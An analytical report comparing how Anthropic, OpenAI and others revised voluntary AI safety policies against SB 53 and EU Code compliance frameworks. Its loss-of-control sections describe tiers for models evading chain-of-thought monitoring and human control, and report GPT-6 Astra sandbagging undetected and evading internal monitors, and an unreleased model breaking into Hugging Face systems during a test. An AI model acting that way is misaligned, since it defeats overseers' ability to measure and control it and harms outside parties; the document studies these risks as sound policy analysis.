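According to Anthropic's announcement, the compliance framework addresses cyber offense, CBRN threats, and AI sabotage and loss of control. It sorts model capabilities into tiers for these risks and describes the safeguards, how the company protects model weights, and how it responds to safety incidents. Anthropic hosts the full text on its trust portal, a website for compliance documents. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how developers revise their frameworks, reproduces the changelog and one security clause. Neither the announcement nor the changelog gives the wording of the tiers.

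Anthropic says its compliance framework addresses SB 53 and other regulatory requirements, while the RSP describes what the company thinks best practice should be, "even when that goes beyond or otherwise differs from current regulatory requirements". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) adds that the company wanted to keep the RSP focused on the risks it prioritizes most, rather than expand it to cover every legal obligation. Anthropic doesn't mention liability, but having separate documents limits it, because SB 53's penalty for broken promises doesn't apply to the RSP.

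The documents also define catastrophe differently. In a footnote to version 3.0 of the RSP, Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilization of global systems, and expressly declines to adopt a statutory definition. Under SB 53, a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people can qualify. A radiological weapon that killed 60 people could therefore count as a catastrophe under the statute but would fall far below the scale the RSP addresses. This difference in definition alone means that a compliance framework has to cover more kinds of risk, whether or not the developer has thought harder about them.

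### The voluntary policy before SB 53

The RSP became less precise well before California had a law. The first version promised a pause if safeguards fell behind and required evaluations every three months. In October 2024, Anthropic reported on its version history page that it had completed its latest evaluations three days late, and that some lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk and concluded that its policies needed more flexibility.

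Version 2.0, published the same day, extended the interval to six months, or less if a model's "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms) grew fourfold before then. It also replaced tests specified in advance with a requirement to argue that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold. Although no regulator could have fined Anthropic for being three days late, the exact deadline made the lapse obvious, and the company loosened it.

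Zhu compared the commitments in successive versions one by one, and counted a change as material if it altered a commitment's scope, trigger, responsible party, strength, disclosure or consequence. Of the 79 material changes in version 2.0, 47 weakened, removed or relocated a commitment, 10 strengthened one and 22 added one. The general promise to pause was one of the commitments weakened. Anthropic would now "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" if it could not immediately put the required safeguards in place. It kept a narrower promise to pause training if a model in training needed stronger security than the company yet had. The counts are approximate because Claude models did the first round of coding and the later reliability checks, and no other person besides Zhu coded the changes independently.

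The next two revisions were small, one adding to the policy and the other loosening it. Version 2.1, in March 2025, added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state's CBRN weapons program, and split the threshold for automated AI research into two levels. Version 2.2, in May 2025, narrowed the security standard for ASL-3, the third of the AI Safety Levels, so that it no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. Previously, the only insiders it did not cover were highly sophisticated ones working for a state.

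### The rewrite of February 2026

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026, eight weeks after SB 53 did. Its central table lists capability thresholds, what Anthropic plans to do at each one, and what it recommends that the whole industry do. Earlier versions presented all the safeguards as Anthropic's own obligations. The most demanding ones are now only recommendations, including RAND Security Level 4, a standard meant to stop even state-level attackers from stealing model weights. Anthropic still commits to maintaining its ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors do, but version 3.0 no longer contains the implied promise to pause.

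Anthropic justified the rewrite as a response to a collective action problem, since the total risk from AI depends on every developer. It argued that if one developer paused to build safeguards while the others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, expected some people to be upset. In a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he argued that the RSP had never been as binding as many assumed, because Anthropic could always revise it and had warned that it might if other developers did not make similar commitments.

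Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund reviewed the rewrite for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Their review, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describes a further reason for the change. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set a threshold for AI research: once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had mitigated the risks from models with misaligned goals. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but said that ruling it out was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgment than it would like. It published a report on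 the model's sabotage risk anyway. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed both the threshold and the duty to write the case. Anthropic may have dropped the threshold because it no longer gave clear answers, but the change also ended an obligation just as its models were getting close to triggering it.

Legal liability is a poor explanation for why Anthropic dropped its pause commitment. California could not have fined Anthropic for breaking it, although a promise the company no longer expected to keep might have counted as a misleading statement. Anthropic's stated reasons concern competition, and it began softening the promise in 2024.

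Anthropic kept part of the promise but made it conditional. In an appendix, it commits to delay development and deployment as needed if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. If all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures, it makes a similar commitment to delay until it matches them. Outsiders would struggle to tell when either condition applied. After readers asked about pausing, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) clarified that the company remained free to pause in other circumstances. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer.

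### Risk Reports and the roadmap

Version 3.0 replaced the promises it removed with two new kinds of document. One is the Risk Report, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months and which covers all its public models and the internal ones that pose significant additional risk. For each threat, the company estimates the risk that remains after its safeguards and considers whether any model has crossed a threshold. It then assesses the overall risk and explains whether it thinks the benefits justify that risk.

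If Anthropic concludes that risk across the industry is high but goes ahead partly because its own models add little to that risk, it must also compare its safeguards with those of its competitors and describe what it has done to warn the public. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors, must approve the report.

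Anthropic must arrange an external review when a report covers a model past the AI research threshold and is too heavily redacted for an outsider to judge its conclusions. It must also arrange a review, public or private, if the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one, a power the Trust gained in version 3.2. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They receive a nearly unredacted report, and in a public review Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. METR published a critical assessment of part of one report in October 2026.

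Williams and Freund note that a Risk Report's contents look broadly similar to what companies must send to regulators under SB 53 and the EU Code. Officials keep most of that material confidential, whereas Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports with redactions, so here the voluntary policy gives the public more information than the law does. The legal duties may still have helped, because a company that already has to prepare such an analysis for regulators can publish a version of it with little extra work.

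The other new document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, sets goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic calls them "public goals against which we will openly grade our progress" and says they are not hard commitments. By April 2026, Anthropic reported that it had met two of them by launching its "moonshot" research projects on security and completing an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. An outsider can easily check whether a project has been announced, but an announcement shows little about whether the models are more secure. Anthropic replaced the goal of launching the projects with more detailed goals for the projects themselves.

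### GovAI's assessment

Williams and Freund first reacted rather negatively to the policy but became more positive as they studied it. They mainly worried that, without the pause commitment, Anthropic is more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Breaking that commitment would have drawn public scrutiny and perhaps regulatory action. Anthropic will probably attract less of either if it acknowledges high risk in a Risk Report and defends deployment anyway. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. A footnote in the old policy let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. They fault Anthropic for not correcting the widespread impression that the commitment was binding.

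Williams and Freund also fear that other companies will cite the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding anything in return. They think Anthropic could have made more unconditional promises with little sacrifice, such as minimum staffing for its roadmap goals or board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability. Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its progress and chooses its redactions. They argue that if collective action is the real problem, Anthropic should, by its own logic, push harder for regulation.

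In the policy's favor, they point out that Anthropic has kept its existing safeguards and weakened only its commitment to stronger ones later. They value the information about internal models, since these can be dangerous before release, and a new promise to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard if the cost is comparable. They prefer an openly explained retreat to a promise the company would not have kept. But they leave open whether the update will do more good than harm, since that depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies respond.

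The case for honesty is persuasive if the old promise would have failed anyway, but weaker if the promise was already influencing decisions inside the company. Anthropic says one of the RSP's past successes was forcing the company to do difficult work, and it hopes the roadmap will do the same without the commitment.

### How changes in one document reached the other

The compliance framework's changelog, which Zhu reproduces, can be set beside the RSP's version history.

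| Date | Responsible Scaling Policy | Frontier Compliance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| 19 December 2025 | Version 2.2 in force | Version 1 published |
| 24 February 2026 | 3.0: complete rewrite | |
| 2 March 2026 | | 1.1: tiers revised for all four EU systemic risks, with first tiers for harmful manipulation |
| 2 April 2026 | 3.1: clearer AI research threshold; freedom to pause stated | |
| 29 April 2026 | 3.2: Long-Term Benefit Trust can request external reviews and must approve the reviewers | |
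| 26 May 2026 | 3.3: new threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons; changed rules for updates between Risk Reports | |
| 8 June 2026 | | 1.2: revised thresholds for AI research and for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 8 July 2026 | 3.4: AI research threshold revised again | |
| 24 July 2026 | | 2: AI research threshold aligned with RSP 3.4 |

Every revision of the compliance framework came soon after a revision of the RSP, and the thresholds for novel weapons and AI research changed in the RSP first. Anthropic said in both places that the new wording of the novel weapons threshold would "better track the threat model of concern". In July, it said it had changed the AI research threshold in the compliance framework to match the RSP. For these two risks, Anthropic seems to work out its thresholds in the voluntary policy and then copy them into the legal document. The legal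 duty did not keep Anthropic from changing the thresholds or lead it to analyze them separately.

The influence runs the opposite way for harmful manipulation. SB 53 doesn't cover it and the RSP has never had a threshold for it, but the EU Code requires signatories to assess it. The Code is most likely why Anthropic added what it called "nascent" tiers for harmful manipulation to the compliance framework in March 2026. By July, Anthropic listed it among the risks that framework covers on its Transparency Hub, a page that tracks its commitments.

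### Thresholds for the same risk

The table shows which risks each document covered in July 2026.

| Risk | RSP 3.4 | Compliance framework, version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Separate thresholds for non-novel and novel weapons | Covered, including a threshold for novel weapons |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | No threshold | Covered |
| Cyber offense | No threshold | Covered |
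| Sabotage and loss of control | Threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Covered |
| Automated AI research | Separate threshold | Tier 2 of sabotage and loss of control |
| Harmful manipulation | No threshold | Early tiers |

Some of the gaps in the RSP are recent. Version 3.0 removed radiological and nuclear risks, which earlier versions had included under CBRN, and all references to cyber operations. Williams and Freund found no explanation in the new policy and suggest that Anthropic may now consider these risks unlikely to cause a catastrophe. That would fit the RSP's high standard for what counts as catastrophic.

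The older versions never had a formal cyber threshold, only a note that the company was actively assessing the capability. The compliance framework has included cyber offense in its tier system from the start. Legal pressure thus led Anthropic to add a category that it had not adopted in two years of voluntary policies. The practical effect is hard to judge, because a company can have safeguards that neither document requires. Anthropic also restricts high-risk cyber uses of its models through its usage rules and gives vetted security professionals wider access to some models.

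For risks that both documents cover, only the RSP's wording allows a close test of measurability. In version 3.0, the threshold for novel weapons was a model that could "significantly help" actors such as a moderately resourced team of experts to cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The word "significantly" is open to wide interpretation. Anthropic now asks whether a well-resourced team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist whom it would otherwise have to recruit. Footnotes describe the team as having millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programs, and put the number of world-leading specialists in the hundreds. They also set the baseline for comparison as a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

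An evaluator could test a model against the newer wording, for example by giving one team the model and another a specialist, then comparing their plans. The revision lowered the required damage from far beyond that of COVID-19 to a comparable level, but it probably made the required capability harder to reach, because the model must now replace a world-leading specialist rather than give significant help.

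The threshold for automated AI research went through more versions. Version 3.0 set it at a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year", which could mean either faster progress in AI or more productive researchers. Anthropic chose the first meaning in version 3.1. The threshold is now crossed if the models can fully replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if the rate of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automated research, in a trend that could lead to even greater acceleration.

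Anthropic's example of doubling starts from a year in which developers use three times as much computing power and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain in effective compute. Doubling that rate would require two such years of progress in one, which is an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) rather than an 18-fold one.

In version 3.4, Anthropic added a second baseline. The rate must now also be double the fastest rate Anthropic has observed over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. The trend must also seem "likely" to produce even greater acceleration, where version 3.1 required only that it "could". Both changes make the threshold harder to cross, although the historical baseline also makes it easier to measure. Sixteen days later, Anthropic changed the compliance framework's threshold to match.

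A numerical threshold doesn't necessarily specify how to test whether a model has crossed it. Anthropic acknowledges in the RSP that it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show this. The EU Code calls for measurable tiers, so the compliance framework should in principle be more specific. The changelog for June 2026 mentions clarifying how the AI research threshold is "operationalized", but the entry doesn't show whether the result was more precise than the RSP.

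### Security promises and the public record

In RSP 2.2, Anthropic committed to developing plans for auditing its security program and expected these to include "a sampling-based audit of the operating effectiveness of the defined controls". It also expected independent checks of its risk assessments and staged attacks by well-known outside experts. RSP 3.0 omits this passage. Zhu found its closest counterpart in version 2 of the compliance framework: "Security controls are regularly tested and independently reviewed to ensure effectiveness."

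The legal wording is less specific. It sets no interval for the tests and refers only to independent review, whereas the old RSP described the outside experts Anthropic wanted. But it is also firmer, because it states that the reviews happen, while the RSP described plans and expectations. If nobody independent had reviewed the controls, California could argue that the statement was false. A company might choose similar wording if it wanted a statement it could always defend. But this is a single clause, which Zhu chose to illustrate how a commitment moved between documents, so it can't be taken to represent the whole framework.

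The RSP also has the better public revision history. Anthropic keeps all the earlier versions on its website and has published redlines, which mark every change in the text, for five of the eight revisions, though not for the largest, version 3.0. Zhu counted 86 material changes in that version, of which 56 weakened, removed or relocated a commitment and only 4 strengthened one. Anthropic's published explanation, about 14,000 words long, clearly identified 28 of the 86 changes, mentioned another 31 only in general terms, and left out 27. One omitted change ended a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, apparently the list that had included cyber operations.

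Later amendments contain smaller changes of this kind. In version 3.0, Anthropic promised all regular-clearance staff the final, unredacted Risk Reports. By version 3.4, it promised unredacted copies to at least 200 employees and minimally redacted copies to the other regular-clearance staff. The new promise is easier to check because it specifies a number, but it lets some employees see less of the reports.

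For the compliance framework, Anthropic promises a changelog with justifications within 30 days of any material update, in language that closely follows SB 53. Zhu found that the company had withdrawn the three earlier versions from its portal. In the March 2026 changelog entry, Anthropic says it revised the tiers for all four systemic risks to "better align with our evolving threat models and capability assessments", a reason that would fit almost any change. The EU's AI Office receives every update, but readers without the December text can't tell whether Anthropic raised or lowered those tiers six days after it rewrote the RSP.

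## OpenAI's two documents compared

On 28 May 2026, five months after Anthropic published its compliance framework, OpenAI published its own, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. The 20-page document is organized around the topics in SB 53 and the EU Code. OpenAI already had a voluntary policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which had been at version 2 since 15 April 2025. When it announced the new document, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, and that the governance framework applies the relevant parts to specific legal obligations. Both documents state their thresholds in full, so readers can check which parts OpenAI carried over.

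SB 53 had by then been in force for almost five months. OpenAI did not say in its announcement which document had served as its framework under the law until May. It was probably the Preparedness Framework, which already covered thresholds, safeguards, outside testing, security and governance. However, that document has a procedure for security incidents but none for critical safety incidents, and it concerns much larger disasters than the statute does. If it was the statutory framework, California's Attorney General could have sued OpenAI for breaking it during those months, when the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, which led to a dispute over whether OpenAI had kept its promises. In that case, publishing a separate compliance framework would have made the voluntary promises unenforceable under SB 53 again.

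### One text for two regimes

OpenAI uses the governance framework as its framework under California's SB 53, so the company must comply with it. In Europe, the document is only the "publicly available summary" of a fuller Safety and Security Framework that the AI Office can read but the public can't.

This arrangement lets OpenAI publish a fairly general text without breaching either set of rules. California has few requirements for a framework's content, and the EU Code has many more but lets signatories publish only a summary. The governance framework doesn't forecast when models will reach the next tier or match safeguards to tiers, though the Code calls for both. Both may well be in the version the AI Office has, but California can enforce only the framework OpenAI published under SB 53.

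OpenAI describes the document it wrote for regulators as "designed to meet the baseline legal requirements" of frontier AI laws, and reserves its voluntary Preparedness Framework for practices that go further. The legal minimum therefore became a target, consistent with the incentive argument, but for only one of the two documents. How much this matters depends on how much of the voluntary policy OpenAI left out of the legal one.

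### What counts as severe harm

Under the Preparedness Framework, harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it causes economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The governance framework uses figures close to California's, which are more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident. Even if "thousands" means only 2,000 people and "hundreds of billions" means $200 billion, the voluntary policy's threshold is 40 times as high for people and 200 times as high for money.

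SB 53 counts serious injuries together with deaths in its casualty figure, but OpenAI's governance framework counts only deaths. A chemical release that killed 10 people and blinded 100 would meet the statutory definition but not OpenAI's number. The omission may have no legal effect, since OpenAI gives the figure only as an example and says elsewhere that its "systemic risks" include catastrophic risks as California defines them. But it suggests that the figure played little part in the analysis, and none of the capability tiers refers to it.

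### The cyber and biological tiers

Tiers 2 and 3 of OpenAI's governance framework copy the Preparedness Framework's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, High and Critical, almost word for word. A model reaches High if it gives novices, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole engineering or synthesis of a biological threat without human intervention once someone connects it to the right equipment. Both documents use the same baseline year and the same definition of a novice.

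The top cyber tier also matches Critical. It describes a model that, without human help, can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a high-level goal. The middle tier differs slightly from High. Both describe a model that removes bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, but the governance framework adds that it must do so by giving "substantial capability uplift to small organizations". This addition makes it clearer who receives the help, but it may also narrow the tier, since a model that helped only a large state's hackers would fit the voluntary framework's wording better than the governance framework's.

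| Risk | Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Governance framework |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | High and Critical thresholds | Tiers 2 and 3 copied; tier 1 new |
| Cyber offense | High and Critical thresholds | Tier 2 adapted, tier 3 copied; tier 1 new |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research category, no threshold | Part of CBRN, but no tier |
| AI self-improvement | High and Critical thresholds | Mentioned under loss of control, no separate tiers |
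| Loss of control | Four related research categories, no thresholds | Three new tiers, mostly exploratory |
| Harmful manipulation | Not covered since April 2025 | Defined, but no tier |

The lowest tiers are new but add little. They cover models that give minimal advantage over public sources, minor help to experts, or help with known methods of attack. OpenAI had removed the "low" and "medium" levels from the Preparedness Framework in 2025 because they had no operational role, and it attaches no consequences to tier 1 either.

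Each tier also comes with examples, but they don't always make it easier to place a model. In the biological table, a tier 1 model "troubleshoots common failure modes without prompting", while a tier 2 model enables "accurate and successful troubleshooting". An evaluator could defend either rating for a model that reliably fixed common laboratory mistakes.

OpenAI thus lowered the level of harm that the document covers without lowering its capability thresholds. This is easy to defend for biological weapons, because a model that lets a novice make a known pathogen could contribute to 60 deaths or 6,000. It is harder to defend for cyberattacks, because a model that helps cause $1 billion of damage could plausibly be much weaker than one that helps cause $200 billion. OpenAI doesn't explain why the same thresholds suit both levels of damage.

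The legal heading of CBRN includes nuclear and radiological weapons, and SB 53 lists both, but OpenAI's tiers mention only biological and chemical weapons and set no threshold for the other two. OpenAI explains that the necessary knowledge is classified, fissile material is hard to get, and nobody can fully study the danger outside a classified setting. The Preparedness Framework gave the same reasons for moving nuclear and radiological risks out of its tracked categories in April 2025.

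### Loss of control

Loss of control is the only risk for which the governance framework has tiers that the voluntary policy, the Preparedness Framework, lacks. The Preparedness Framework covers the subject under four research categories: long-range autonomy, sandbagging (deliberately doing worse in tests), autonomous replication, and undermining safeguards. OpenAI defines each category and lists a possible response, but sets no thresholds.

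In the governance framework, OpenAI combines autonomy and deception into a single scale:

- A tier 1 model reliably completes complex tasks but falls short of human experts, and deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted tests.
- A tier 2 model is broadly equivalent to a human expert on long tasks. It can reliably evade several methods of detection, including monitoring of its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts.
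- A tier 3 model outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out that it is evading human control.

The tiers for loss of control give an evaluator something to test, such as whether a model can hide flaws in software that survive expert review. OpenAI probably included them because the EU Code asks for them, which SB 53 doesn't specifically do. But OpenAI calls the tiers "exploratory" except for risks from AI self-improvement, and ties no particular safeguard to any of them. The voluntary policy's research categories have clearer consequences in some respects. For instance, if a model sandbags, OpenAI may assume a conservative upper bound on its real ability.

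The Preparedness Framework sets the Critical threshold for self-improvement at either a superhuman research-scientist agent or a sustained fivefold acceleration of progress. In OpenAI's example of that acceleration, an improvement as large as the one from o1 to o3 takes four weeks instead of the roughly 20 it would have taken in 2024. An outsider with the right data could check for such a speedup. Oddly, the governance framework omits the self-improvement tiers and these measurements, even though OpenAI treats the tiers as settled by exempting them from the "exploratory" label.

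OpenAI had an early chance to use the new scale when it released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could underperform in evaluations without being detected and could sometimes evade internal monitors during sabotage tasks. Tier 2 of the new scale requires a model to evade detection "reliably", so Astra's rating is arguable. The overview rates the model's cyber capability under the Preparedness Framework but discusses evasion of monitoring without mentioning any tier.

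### Harmful manipulation

OpenAI's voluntary policy once covered persuasion. The first version of the Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked it as a category with its own thresholds. A model reached the Critical level if it could produce content persuasive enough to make almost anyone act on a belief that went against their own interest.

OpenAI dropped the persuasion category in version 2. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) put the change in its headline. By then the company tracked only risks that were plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allowed, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit these criteria, citing its definition of severe harm, and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. It said it would handle the rest through its rules for model behavior, a ban on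 using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found OpenAI's argument for removing persuasion unconvincing. He accepted that dealing with persuasion is partly up to society, but argued that this didn't excuse OpenAI from doing its own share. He also put the argument to OpenAI's o3 model, which called it "logically coherent but strategically unconvincing" and recommended restoring persuasion at least as a research category.

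OpenAI returned to the subject 13 months later in the governance framework, calling it harmful manipulation, as the EU Code does. It defines this as the strategic distortion of human behavior, including through influence operations and election interference. It then refers to "this risk tier" without describing one. OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm for the other three risks but says its approach to harmful manipulation is still at an early stage. It adds that monitoring after release may work better than testing a model beforehand.

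That last argument has some force, because an influence operation depends on accounts, audiences and repetition, which a laboratory test of one conversation would miss. But it doesn't explain the missing tier, since the Code calls for measurable tiers for all four named risks. The fuller document may contain one. Anthropic, at least, reported adding early tiers for manipulation to its compliance framework. On the public evidence, OpenAI restored a heading and a definition because of the law, but its voluntary 2023 policy was more informative about what level of persuasion would worry the company.

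### What happens at a threshold

OpenAI copied most of the cyber and biological thresholds but not the actions that follow from them. Under the Preparedness Framework, a model that reaches the High threshold must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release. A model that reaches Critical must also have them during development, and OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified a Critical standard of protection.

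Tier 3 in the governance framework describes the same abilities but omits the promise to halt. OpenAI applies one general rule to every tier. It will use "appropriate" safeguards, and it won't deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds "acceptable" levels, which it doesn't define, unless it adds further measures. A company could train a tier 3 model, keep it in the laboratory and comply with this rule without stopping anything.

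The voluntary rule also has weaknesses. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of version 2, praises the clearer connection between tests and safeguards but objects that OpenAI never states how confident it must be that the safeguards work. The critique concludes that without such a standard, the policy "isn't much of a commitment". Version 2 also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must then publicly acknowledge the change, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the competitor. The governance framework has no such exception, though it leaves room for one by not defining "acceptable".

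Even so, outsiders can check OpenAI's conduct against the promise to "halt further development", and the governance framework contains no equivalent. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. Version 2 sets out detailed security requirements only for High. OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that didn't meet its stricter new controls, but let other work continue.

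The legal document adds some procedures. In it, OpenAI describes a plan for detecting, investigating and reporting safety incidents. The company will write down why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might make that judgment wrong. Every six months, it will decide whether to update the reports on its most capable models, although it can skip an update if, for example, it plans to release a more capable model within a month. The Preparedness Framework has no equivalent schedule. These additions are consistent with the American evidence that a legal duty mainly fills gaps in coverage.

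The security chapter is also fairly easy to check. OpenAI says it encrypts model weights in storage and in transit, holds ISO 27001 certification, and undergoes SOC 2 Type II audits, the last two being standard outside assessments of information security. Legal pressure may not be the only reason for this precision. Dion Hinchcliffe, an analyst at the Futurum Group, told CIO Dive that large companies already prefer suppliers that can demonstrate disciplined testing and safeguards.

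### Models used inside the company

The voluntary policy, the Preparedness Framework, covers more of OpenAI's internal use of its models. It applies to agents "deployed only internally" if they substantially advance what AI can do. It also requires safeguards against a misaligned model (one that pursues goals its developers didn't intend) before large-scale internal use of any model at the High cyber level. The critique of version 2 welcomes this attention to internal risks but notes that only the cyber category triggers such safeguards.

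The governance framework covers released models and, "in some cases", the risk that internal models get around oversight. OpenAI doesn't specify the cases. The wording on internal models follows the last item on California's list of required topics. An internal model that helped an employee steal information about biological weapons, without evading oversight itself, would apparently fall outside this part of the document.

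The legal document also depends on how the law defines a covered model, which is based partly on how much computing power was used in training. The Preparedness Framework has no such cutoff, so it would still apply if OpenAI found a way to build a dangerous model with much less computing power.

### Who decides

The Preparedness Framework sets out who makes each decision at OpenAI. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, then recommends whether to release the model. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can accept the remaining risk. Management appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without them. The policy states that the group cannot "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

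The governance framework is clearer about which company answers to which regulator. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with SB 53 and OpenAI Ireland Limited for complying with the EU Code, and the Irish company's board oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. But OpenAI doesn't name who approves a model, writing only that one with acceptable risk "may be approved". For more detail, it refers readers to the Preparedness Framework's appendix on the decision process. A regulator might argue that this reference makes the appendix part of the legal framework, though OpenAI could reply that it was only pointing readers to more information.

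In *From Risk Framework to Public Claim*, Samadi (2026) sees documents like these as useful even when management keeps its discretion, because once a company names its reports and approval steps, outsiders can ask which report and whose approval support a claim that a model is safe. Here, the voluntary document provides most of this benefit because it names the Capabilities Report, the Safeguards Report and the person who accepts the risk.

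### How the documents change

OpenAI's legal department oversees revisions of the governance framework and determines which updates it needs to remain "state-of-the-art". The department also weighs the factors behind the annual assessment, such as changes in the law, new model capabilities and incidents elsewhere in the industry. The Safety Advisory Group, the heads of safety and preparedness, the general counsel and several other executives may propose changes. For the Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and management decides. Lawyers may well advise on both documents, but they have the formal task of judging whether the safety content is up to date only for the governance framework.

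OpenAI promises a better record of changes in its governance framework, the legal document, than in its voluntary Preparedness Framework. It will present material updates to the governance framework to the Safety and Security Committee and to the Irish company's board, and will publish a changelog with reasons within 30 days, the deadline in SB 53. Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework includes a useful list of 12 changes, such as removing persuasion and giving safety drills a lower priority. But OpenAI promises only to review that framework at least once a year and sets no deadline for explaining changes. The governance framework's first changelog will show whether the legal duty produces better explanations than OpenAI gave voluntarily.

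So far, events have put more pressure on the voluntary document than the law has. In version 2, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached the Critical level, but Astra reached that level before the update. By 18 August 2026, one of OpenAI's unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework and needed a broader approach. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) described this as a rewrite. Two weeks later, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the Critical level and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. The post still linked to the April 2025 update.

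Some of the new rules appeared in blog posts instead. In the August post, OpenAI required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting concerning activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. The company estimated that monitoring takes computing power equal to roughly 20% of what it monitors. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, adds that the company is working on a framework for the safety documentation that developers should have to produce before they continue a frontier training run.

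The August post is more exact about monitoring than either of OpenAI's frameworks. SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk would also cover the post, but OpenAI needs no changelog or justification to change a rule that appears only there.

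## Documents rewritten for the law: Google, xAI and Meta

Google, xAI and Meta each kept a single safety framework and revised it. xAI published its version for SB 53 on 30 December 2025, two days before the act took effect, and replaced it on 30 June 2026. Meta published its revision on 7 April 2026 and Google on 17 April. Because each company has only one framework, a promise it deletes is usually no longer a public commitment. By contrast, a promise that Anthropic or OpenAI leaves out of its compliance framework may still stand in its voluntary policy.

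### What a before-and-after comparison can show

Because two versions of one document share most of their sentences, we can see exactly which promises a company kept, cut or reworded, without having to allow for differences in size or house style between companies. But the comparison doesn't show why the company made an edit. Between the autumn of 2025 and the summer of 2026, models became much better at hacking, testers developed new evaluations and some developers changed strategy. A company might have rewritten its chapter on cyberattacks in those months regardless of the law.

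The earlier versions also show some legal influence. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) already refers to "systemic risk" and "post-market monitoring", two terms from the Code. A comparison that starts with that version will miss any changes the Code had already caused.

Unlike Google and xAI, Meta refused to sign the Code, so comparing the three companies' documents gives a rough check on the Code's influence. If Google and xAI cover a subject that Meta leaves out, the Code is a more likely cause than California's law, which applies to all three. With only three companies, the comparison is only suggestive.

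### xAI's two numerical limits

xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025) covered only future models that the company had not begun to develop. xAI promised an update within three months but took six. The finished policy, xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), appeared on 20 August 2025 and set two numerical limits for deploying a system.

One limit, on dangerous knowledge, allowed xAI to deploy a system only if it answered fewer than 5% of a set of restricted questions about biology and chemistry. xAI had compiled these, along with harmless questions on the same subjects, with SecureBio, a biosecurity organization. The other limit required a model's dishonesty rate to be below 50% on MASK, a test in which testers ask a model something neutrally, then pressure it to lie, and compare its answers.

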